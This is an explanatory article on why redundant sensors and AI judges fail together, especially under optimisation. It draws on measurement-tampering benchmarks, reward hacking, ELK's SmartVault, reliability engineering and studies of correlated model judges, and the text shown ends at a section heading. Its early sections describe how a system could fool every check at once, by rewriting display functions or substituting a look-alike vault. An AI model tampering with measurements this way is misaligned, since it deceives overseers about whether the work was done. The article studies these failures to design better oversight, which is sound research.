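# Why redundant sensors fail together under optimisation pressure

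## Redundant measurements and how they can be fooled

Redundant sensors are several measurements of the same outcome. People use them so that a fault in one does not decide the result. A vault has more than one camera, a programmer runs more than one test on a function, and a company that grades written answers may ask several raters for a score. The people using these measurements expect them to go wrong occasionally, but rarely together and in the same direction.

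That expectation is reasonable for accidents, but much less so when a person or a machine chooses actions for how well they score on the measurements, because one action can sometimes make every measurement show success when the outcome never happened. This matters particularly in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers often train a system by rewarding it for measured success.

### Terms

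A *sensor*, or *measurement*, is anything that reports on whether an outcome occurred, such as a camera, a thermometer, a software test, a human rater or a learned judge (a model that gives scores). *Ground truth* is whether the outcome really occurred. Sensors are *redundant* when they report on the same outcome, so that one can make up for an error in another.

A *joint failure* happens when all the sensors, or enough of them to decide the result, are wrong in the same direction on the same case. Wrongly reporting success is usually more dangerous than wrongly reporting failure, because it puts a bad result into use rather than wasting some work. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls a case a *fake positive* when every sensor reports success but the outcome did not occur. It avoids the term "false positive" because that usually describes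 a model's wrong prediction, not a mismatch between the measurements and the world.

A fake positive can occur without anyone interfering with a sensor. One of their examples is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes two tests, one with 1 and 1 and the other with 2 and 2. The tests work exactly as written, but both miss the error because each uses two equal numbers.

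*Measurement tampering* is manipulating the measurements so that they indicate success, without achieving the outcome itself. For example, a coding system tampers if it alters its tests until they pass and never writes the function. Roger and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where the sensors are too robust to fail together by chance, so their joint failure takes some "intention". The wider definition doesn't require intention, because a search can produce the same result without it.

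*Optimisation pressure* is the selection of actions or outputs for their measured score, by search, training or planning. A procedure that tries ten thousand programs and keeps the highest-scoring one exerts this pressure without any intent to deceive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, illustrates the effect with a cleaning robot. In ordinary use, the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach use seems a fair measure of cleaning. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, which economists call Goodhart's law.

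### The diamond in the vault

Roger and colleagues illustrate these distinctions with short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, an object holding a list that at first contains only a diamond. It then runs two pieces of code, one from a "protector" and one from a "robber". Either can add or remove items and redefine parts of the program itself.

At the end, the program prints three readings: the highest shine of any item in the vault, the highest hardness, and a text description of the vault. A diamond has a shine of 5 and a hardness of 5, and its name appears in the description. The ground truth is whether a diamond object is still in the list after both pieces of code have run.

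| What happens in the program | Shine check | Hardness check | Name check | Diamond still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the vault | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| The robber takes the diamond | fail | fail | fail | no |
| A hard rock goes in, the diamond goes out | fail | pass | fail | no |
| The same, with the shine and name functions rewritten | pass | pass | pass | no |
| A look-alike replaces the whole vault | pass | pass | pass | no |
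| The robber takes the diamond and the text function is overwritten | fail | fail | pass | no |
| The robber takes the diamond and the print function is overwritten | pass | pass | pass | no |

An honest pass can include a robbery. In one version, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, and the robber takes the last item, which is the glass. The diamond stays in the vault, so the checks are right to pass. In an honest fail, the robber takes the diamond, and the checks find no shine, hardness or name in the empty vault. All the readings change because they all respond to the same diamond, as the vault's owner wants.

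The fake positive that Roger and colleagues work through needs more preparation. Before the robber acts, the protector puts a rock at the front of the list, makes the shine function always return 5, and makes the description function always describe a vault with a diamond in it. The robber then takes the last item, the diamond. The shine and description checks no longer measure anything. The hardness check still works, but it measures the rock instead of the diamond.

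Each of these changes fools only one check. If the protector had only added the rock, the hardness reading would have contradicted the other two, and a careful owner would have had a reason to look inside. Redundancy helps most when tampering has several parts that must all succeed, because a partial success leaves a visible disagreement between the measurements. Roger and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting this kind of tampering than about detecting tampering that can interfere with all the measurements at once.

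### One change, several checks

Their programs also allow for that second kind. One possible action replaces the vault with a fake whose properties resemble those of a vault with a diamond in it. The shine, hardness and description checks all look up the same variable, `vault`, so a single assignment can make all three run on an object built to satisfy them, with no change to the checks themselves.

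Adding a fourth check, such as one for weight, would help the owner less than it seems. If the new check also reads from `vault`, the tamperer still makes only one substitution, but the look-alike must match one more property. The check's value depends on how hard that property is to imitate, so the owner cannot work it out by counting checks.

The other kind of single change affects how the readings are displayed after the checks have run. The owner sees every reading through Python's built-in `print` function, and the possible actions include overwriting built-in functions. A replacement could print "5" whenever it receives a number or an empty value, and the diamond's name whenever it receives the vault. The shine and hardness functions would correctly find nothing in the empty vault, but their findings would never appear on the screen.

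Overwriting another built-in, `str`, which turns an object into text, has a much smaller effect because only the name check uses it. `str` and `print` are equally easy to overwrite, and neither appears in the list of checks, but more checks depend on `print`. Engineers would call the loss of all the readings through `print` a common-cause failure, meaning that several components fail from one shared cause.

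The example shows that joint failures of each kind can exist in one small system, but not how often a real optimiser would find them. The researchers generated its programs by randomly combining templates they had written by hand, with one to four actions for the protector and three to five for the robber, and they set the proportion of fake positives themselves. No system learned to steal the diamond. Roger and colleagues describe their datasets as toy versions of measurement tampering for this reason.

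### Where the idea comes from

The concern appeared in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, some years before the vault programs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats it as part of *reward hacking*, in which a system obtains a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. In the survey's example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess may close its eyes. Closing its eyes would also defeat any number of additional visual checks.

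One remedy the survey proposes is to combine several rewards by taking their average, minimum or some quantile. The rewards could be different physical implementations of the same mathematical function, or different stand-ins for the same informal goal. The survey expects the combination to be harder to hack, but warns that it does not rule out behaviours that "affect all the reward functions in a correlated manner". It does not develop the point. The choice of rule matters when only some of the rewards are wrong, since a minimum lets one accurate low reading block a false success that an average might let through. But an action that raises all the rewards also raises their minimum.

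The Python programs later borrowed their form of the problem from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published by the Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the equipment, so an AI system does it. A model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted pictures look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for the actions with the best predicted result.

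Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. If one of them ends with a diamond on the screen, the system may have protected the diamond, swapped it for a fake, or tampered with the camera. The search compares only predicted pictures, which are the same in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Yet a model that correctly predicts the picture after tampering must somehow have taken the tampering into account. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this information "latent knowledge" and looks for a way to train the model to report it.

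Christiano and colleagues consider the obvious alternative of adding more sensors, including cameras that watch one another, so that it is hard to tamper with them all at once. They think this is sensible but are unwilling to rely on it. They argue that it may stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and that an owner who must keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in an unstable position. Because they are looking for methods that hold up in the worst case, their argument is a reason to want something better than redundancy, but it isn't evidence that redundancy usually fails.

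Others suggested refinements, such as holding some sensors back and showing their readings only to the human judge. In reply, the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) describes a system that searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. In a more extreme case, an army of tiny machines dismantles the objects in the room and replaces them with imitations. If someone broke an egg to test the room, the machines would produce the sound of cracking and a yolk. The example is far-fetched, and the post claims only that such failures are possible and allows that the proposals may work in practice. The example does show a limit to redundancy, since further sensors of any sort add nothing if an imitation reproduces the result of every experiment the owner can perform.

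The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a more modest case. A diamond sits on a pressure plate in a simple grid world, and two cameras face it. The cameras measure colour and the plate measures weight, so the sensors respond to different physical properties, as a designer would normally recommend. A robot can still fool them by pushing diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and putting an object of the right weight on the plate, so no single object has to match the diamond in both colour and weight.

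### Accidents and selection

If three sensors each wrongly report success in 1 of every 100 cases in which the outcome did not occur, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of those cases, or one in a million. This figure applies to cases that arise without regard to the sensors' readings.

Now let a search draw possible actions at random and keep the first one that passes all three sensors. Let *r* be the share of possible actions that really achieve the outcome, assuming that these always pass, and let *f* be the share that are fake positives. The chance that the search ends on a fake positive is

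*f* / (*r* + *f*).

On an easy task, where one action in ten really succeeds and the fraction of actions that fool all the sensors, *f*, is one in a million, the chance that the first apparent success is fake is about 1 in 100,000, so the sensors are reliable. On a hard task, where only one action in a hundred million really succeeds, that chance is about 99 in 100. The sensors are no worse and *f* has hardly changed, but real successes are so rare that the search will almost certainly find a fake one first, after roughly a million attempts.

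This calculation is generous to the sensors, because it keeps their errors independent and lets the search draw blindly. Training and planning can use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The question is therefore why a small chance of joint failure by accident says so little about joint failure under optimisation, and the answer lies in three features of how sensors and searches are arranged:

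- A *shared upstream channel* is a variable that lies between the ground truth and every sensor, so that setting it sets all the readings, as with the look-alike vault.
- A *common observation pipeline* is a stage of recording, transmission, processing or display that every reading passes through after the sensors, so that one change there can alter them all, as with the `print` function.
- *Adversarial correlation* is agreement between errors that arises because a search chose the cases in which they agree, and it can occur even when the sensors share no component at all.

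## Independence in reliability engineering and common-cause failure

The one-in-a-million figure for three sensors came from multiplying their separate error rates. Reliability engineers use the same multiplication to decide how many sensors a reactor or a chemical plant needs, and they have known for decades that it can greatly underestimate the risk of joint failure. They have corrections that make the estimates much better for accidents, but they still assume that nothing is steering the plant towards a joint failure.

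### What independence buys

The probability that two sensors, A and B, both fail is

Pr(A fails) × Pr(B fails, given that A has failed).

Two sensors, A and B, are independent if A's failure doesn't change B's chance of failing. B's failure rate given that A has failed is then the same as its ordinary rate, so the chance that both fail is the product of their separate rates. This is the product rule. Two independent sensors that each fail 1 time in 1,000 fail together 1 time in 1,000,000. With a third independent sensor of the same kind, all three would fail together 1 time in a billion.

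Such low failure rates are hard to demonstrate without multiplying the rates of individual sensors. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a safety system must handle about 4,600 demands (occasions on which it has to act) in a row without failing before its owner can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, 99% confidence in a rate of 1 in a million would take about 4.6 million demands. Testing each sensor separately and multiplying the results takes far fewer demands, but the answer is reliable only if the sensors fail independently.

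The effect of redundancy also depends on how the system combines its sensors. Engineers call a system *k-out-of-n* if it works as long as at least *k* of its *n* units work. Suppose pressure sensors must shut down a plant when the pressure gets too high. In a 1-out-of-2 system, either sensor can trigger the shutdown, so the plant is in danger only if both fail to detect the rise. But a false alarm from either sensor also stops the plant.

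A 2-out-of-3 system waits until two sensors agree. It misses a dangerous rise when two or three sensors miss it, which for independent sensors with failure probability *p* happens with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million, three times the figure for the 1-out-of-2 system. But if each sensor also gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, false shutdowns fall from about 2 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. Many plant owners would accept that trade-off.

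The same arithmetic applies to sensors that check for success rather than danger. An owner who accepts a result only when every sensor reports success has a 1-out-of-*n* system against fake positives. Accepting a majority vote gives weaker protection.

Dependence between units can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how many units it needs. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024) simulated three-unit systems with increasingly dependent failures in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*. As dependence increased, the system that needed only one working unit became less reliable. The system that needed all three became more reliable, because three units that fail together give one chance of an early failure instead of three. Results were mixed for the system that needed two. Redundant sensors that guard against a false success are mostly like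 the system that needed only one.

### Root causes and coupling factors

Two pressure sensors may measure the same vessel through the same tap, a small opening in its wall. If solids plug the tap, neither sensor can detect a rise in pressure, even though both are working properly. A technician can cause the same failure by miscalibrating both sensors. *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand's set of lecture slides on risk assessment, uses this example to show how a common-cause failure differs from two separate breakdowns. The tap is a simple case of a shared upstream channel.

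Rausand divides the shared cause into a *root cause*, which explains why a unit failed, and a *coupling factor*, which explains why the same thing happened to several units. In the example, the solids are a root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. An engineer can act on either, by filtering the fluid or by giving each sensor its own tap. Separate taps also protect against causes of blockage that nobody has thought of.

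Engineers find coupling factors by looking for similarities between components. Rausand's list includes the same design, hardware, software, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location. Some of these are easy to miss because they do not appear on a drawing of the system. For example, two sensors from different manufacturers, in different rooms, may be calibrated by the same technician using the same faulty reference gauge.

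The failures need not happen at the same moment. Humidity in a production room makes every gas detector there more likely to fail, but the detectors may stop working weeks apart. If nobody inspects them in between, the room will have no working detector when gas finally leaks.

### The beta-factor model

The *beta-factor model* corrects the product rule with one additional number. β is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables all the units at once. If a sensor fails with probability *p*, it fails from a shared cause with probability β*p* and on its own with probability (1 − β)*p*. Two sensors fail together either because a shared cause occurs or because each happens to fail on its own:

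β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, shared causes produce 5 joint failures in 100,000 demands, and coincidence adds about 0.1. The total of about 5.1 is about 50 times the product rule's prediction. The table shows how many times all the sensors fail per million demands.

| Number of sensors | Independent | β = 1% | β = 5% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
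| 2 | 1 | 11 | 51 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

A second sensor is still well worth having because, even at β = 10%, it cuts failures by a factor of ten. A third barely helps, because it reduces only coincidental failures, which are already rare. Reducing joint failures further requires reducing the shared causes. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) likewise argues that, in space systems, no number of redundant units can bring the failure probability below that of the common cause. Jones puts common causes at about one tenth of all failures and concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

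The beta-factor model somewhat overstates this limit because it assumes that a failure affects either one unit or all of them, whereas a real cause may disable two sensors out of four. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat trace the model to the nuclear industry in 1974 and find that it predicts well for two units but is too pessimistic for larger numbers. They count 20 versions of it, several of which add parameters for failures that affect only some of the units.

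Rausand also points out an odd side effect of the model. It holds each unit's total failure rate constant, so when an engineer removes a shared cause and lowers β, the calculated rate of independent failures goes up. For example, fitting a separate tap would appear to make each sensor less reliable on its own. A variant called the C-factor model avoids this by defining shared failures as a proportion of the independent ones.

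### Where the value of β comes from

Engineers estimate β from operating records, expert judgement or checklists. In the original nuclear model, β came from operating experience. But common-cause failures are rare, so even a large industry has data on few of them, and a newly designed system has no operating records.

Checklists fill this gap. The one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, differences in technology, staff training, and control of temperature and humidity. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of β. Rausand gives a range of 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves, and 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process the sensors' signals. The 5% in the calculation above is therefore an ordinary value for a sensor.

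An older checklist, Humphreys' method, grades a system from A (poor) to E (ideal) under eight headings. The worst grade throughout gives a β of 30%, and the best gives 0.1%. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted this method to the software of nuclear control systems. They had to raise the upper limit on β to 99.9% because identical copies of a program contain identical defects, so almost any failure can be shared. They also replaced the heading for physical separation with one for the similarity of the inputs, because moving a copy to another room does not protect it from an input that makes the program fail.

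### Why separate design does not give independence

One way to try to avoid the defects that identical copies share is to have different people design each unit. In software this is called *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. All the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer.

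In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a model that explains why this hope can fail even when the teams work separately. Their model treats a team's program as a random draw from all the programs that a team might produce from one specification. The *difficulty* θ(*x*) of an input *x* is the probability that such a program fails on *x*. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use, E[θ], is the failure probability of a typical program.

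Now pick two programs separately. On any particular input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)². Averaging this over the inputs gives

Pr(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The product rule predicts the squared mean, (E[θ])². The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, two separately written programs will on average fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

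For example, suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, while each of the remaining 1% causes one program in ten to fail. A typical program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of its inputs, or 1 in 1,000. The product rule predicts that two programs will fail together on 1 input in 1,000,000, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The variance accounts for 0.000099 of this, and the squared mean for the remaining 0.000001.

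The programs fail together a hundred times more often than they would if their failures were independent, although no team copied another. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, and on hard inputs the other program fails 1 time in 10 rather than 1 time in 1,000. A third program would reduce joint failures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. This tenfold gain is larger than the beta-factor model allows, but far smaller than the thousandfold gain that independence would bring.

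The result is an average over all the pairs of programs that the process could produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that both programs come from the same kind of process. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption and considered teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or algorithms. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*) or θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*), and the formula becomes

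Pr(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose again that each method has trouble with 1% of inputs. If these are the same inputs, the result is again 1 joint failure in 10,000. If they are entirely different inputs, the programs never fail together, which is better than independence. The product rule is exactly right if one in every hundred of the inputs that are hard for one method is also hard for the other.

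Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies this argument about software to hardware as well, with the operating environment in place of the input. Two cameras may both fail in the dark, whereas a scale doesn't need light. Designers use this principle when they give an aircraft several instruments that estimate its speed or altitude by different physical means. The benefit depends on the instruments failing in different conditions, and even instruments that look very different may share a weakness.

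### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence in software is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same program, a simplified part of an anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another.

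Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of the 241 values in the output differed.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so one university's teaching does not explain them.

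Some of the faults came from the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the case of 180 degrees. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. But a shared mistake did not always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. This fault made their programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

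Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and later work gives this caution some support. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a subsequent experiment in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced coincident failures.

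### Repetitions with AI coding agents

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, have made it practical to repeat on a larger scale the experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a version of the same program. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original anti-missile specification to 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They then tested the 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests on a million random inputs.

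More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. Failures among the others again overlapped, with two or more programs failing together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of these failures came from the same error. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in line. The error appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal and in programs from several different agents, so mixing languages and suppliers did not remove it.

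Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and counted how often the majority was wrong. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Voting corrected isolated faults very well but did almost nothing about the common one, a difference that is not visible in the averages. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the single-program average, but the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. Voting could not correct an error shared by two of the three programs. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical program with the circle error.

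Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published in July, covered many more tasks: 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They measured how much of the possible benefit a vote delivers:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

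A score of 1 would mean that voting works as well as it would if failures were independent, and 0 would mean that it adds nothing. Voting scored 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. The share of problems solved without any error rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. When all the programs came from the same model, the score fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Changing the language made some difference, and changing the prompt made very little.

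Part of this shortfall comes from the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. The calculation for independent failures treats all tests as equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty counts as dependence. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing ordinary and extreme inputs separately, but about 66% of program pairs still failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on extreme inputs.

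In the same study, no combination of the twelve models did better than the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of its members reached 0.98 alone. None of the twelve was among the largest models available, so the exact figures may not apply to better ones. The comparison still shows that an owner should test the best single unit before paying for a vote that includes weaker ones.

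Almeida and colleagues tested the more hopeful part of the theory, that different methods can have different weaknesses. They took contest programs written by people before AI models were in common use, along with programs written by AI models, and paired them within and across the two groups. A pair failed only if both programs were wrong. For one task, with programs that each failed about 1 time in 10,000, pairing two human-written programs reduced failures by a factor of 168, pairing two AI-written programs by a factor of 3,344, and pairing one of each by a factor of 6,342. Independent failures would have given a factor of 10,000.

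In some groups of programs for the same task, the mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the human-written and AI-written programs tended to fail on different tests. On one task, about three quarters of the tests defeated some 43% of the human-written programs but only about 2.5% of those from commercial AI models. On another task the pattern reversed, and the AI models failed on nearly all the tests that people found fairly easy. Negative covariance therefore does occur in practice, but the designer has to measure it for each task and cannot infer it from the programs having different authors.

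### What the corrected models still assume

All these models describe how often failures happen when nobody is selecting for them. β is a historical frequency, whether it comes directly from past plants' records or from a checklist that engineers have fitted to such experience. Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over the inputs that occur in use. Littlewood and colleagues emphasise that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that the same program may be much less reliable in another.

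In the earlier example, two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000 because only 1% of inputs are hard. If every input were hard, the same two programs would fail together on 1 input in 100.

In an ordinary plant, solids collect in a pressure tap because of the fluid and the maintenance schedule, and a tap that two sensors share is no more likely to become blocked than a tap that serves one. A system that selects actions for the sensor readings they produce can search for this shared weak point. A tap that fails by accident once in 20,000 demands may then fail whenever blocking it produces the best score.

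## Independence in statistics: votes, averages and correlated judges

Statisticians make a more general case for redundancy than engineers do, one that applies to any group of fallible measurements, including voters and AI models that grade other models' work. A large enough group can be almost perfectly reliable even if its members are only slightly better than chance, but this depends on independence as heavily as the product rule does. When the members' errors are correlated, the benefit of adding members levels off, often after the first few.

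### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote when one option is correct. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, greater than one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

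If each voter is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%. In a large group, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*, the chance that each voter is right, so the majority is almost certain to be right if *p* is above one half and wrong if it is below.

Voters often violate the independence premise even when they never influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses and sat in the same hot room. If a witness lies convincingly, many of them are likely to make the same mistake. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the theorem requires the truth itself, such as the defendant's guilt, to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a trial, the latest common cause is usually the evidence.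 Adding jurors then makes the group surer of what the evidence suggests but doesn't correct misleading evidence.

If cases with sound evidence and cases with misleading evidence are considered separately, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent within each group, but the other premise then fails because most jurors are wrong when the evidence misleads them. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of cases, where each juror is right 80% of the time, and misleading in 10%, where each is right 30% of the time. A single juror is right in 75% of cases overall. A huge jury is right in nearly all the sound cases and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 90% however many jurors are added.

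### The variance of an average

Many sensors report a number instead of a vote, and their owner averages the numbers. Suppose *J* sensors measure the same quantity, and each sensor's error averages zero over many cases and has variance σ² (the average of the squared error). Let ρ be the correlation between any two sensors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

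The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are *J* variances of σ² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by *J*, and therefore divides its variance by *J*²:

(*J*σ² + *J*(*J* − 1)ρσ²) ÷ *J*² = σ²(1/*J* + ((*J* − 1)/*J*)ρ).

The same expression can be written as

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*J*.

The second term comes from sensor-specific error and shrinks as the owner adds sensors. The first comes from common-mode error and does not depend on *J*. If ten thermometers hang on the same sunlit wall, averaging them reduces the effect of their individual faults, but the average is still too high because the sun heats them all.

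The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent sensors whose average would be equally precise. The average of *n* independent sensors has variance σ²/*n*, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

*n* = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ).

As *J* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The table shows how quickly it levels off.

| Number of sensors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
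|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

A thousand sensors whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 are worth fewer than five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind for sources with normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low".

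The effective number of votes describes the precision of an average. It does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which needs a model of how judges reach a yes or a no. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each judge forms a hidden score for each case and approves if the score passes a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the judges and part is the judge's own. The correlation between two judges' hidden scores is their *latent correlation*, and if it is ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

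Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

as the committee grows, where *p* is the accuracy of one judge and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges who are right 80% of the time, with a latent correlation of 0.6, this limit is about 14%. An unlimited number of judges would therefore cut the error rate only from 20% to 14%.

A latent correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since Li and Hai measured roughly that average between downloadable AI models from different families (lines of related models, usually from one developer) on four tasks, including checking facts and reviewing code. When they sampled the same model several times, the median latent correlation was 1.00, so asking one model repeatedly added almost nothing.

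### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number of votes for a panel of nine AI models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as the ground truth.

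Error rates for individual judges ranged from 28% to 36% of the pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of these pairs and disagreed about the label on the other 22. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs in total and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on more than 99.9% of their unanimous verdicts.

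Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns as the real judges but voted independently, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority and 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the real panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

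A simple majority treats every judge equally. Kohli tried to recover some of the loss by giving more weight to accurate judges, and by using a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone. Over four datasets, these closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. A third method, which took account of the correlations between judges, closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. On the pairs where all nine judges were wrong, no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer.

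Some of these errors are open to dispute. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, where the most common human label may be only one reasonable reading. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 1.99 votes on a different task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two responses.

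Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same loss with newer models. Their main panel used five models with downloadable weights, each with two styles of prompt, and these ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading commercial models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

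A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be accurate. The majority vote of those three commercial models was right on 93.3% of the test pairs. A panel of eleven models, six commercial and five downloadable, was worth 3.8 votes but was right on only 91.5%. It had more independent information but also several weaker voters. An owner who wants accurate decisions therefore has to measure accuracy as well as correlation.

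### What makes judges err alike

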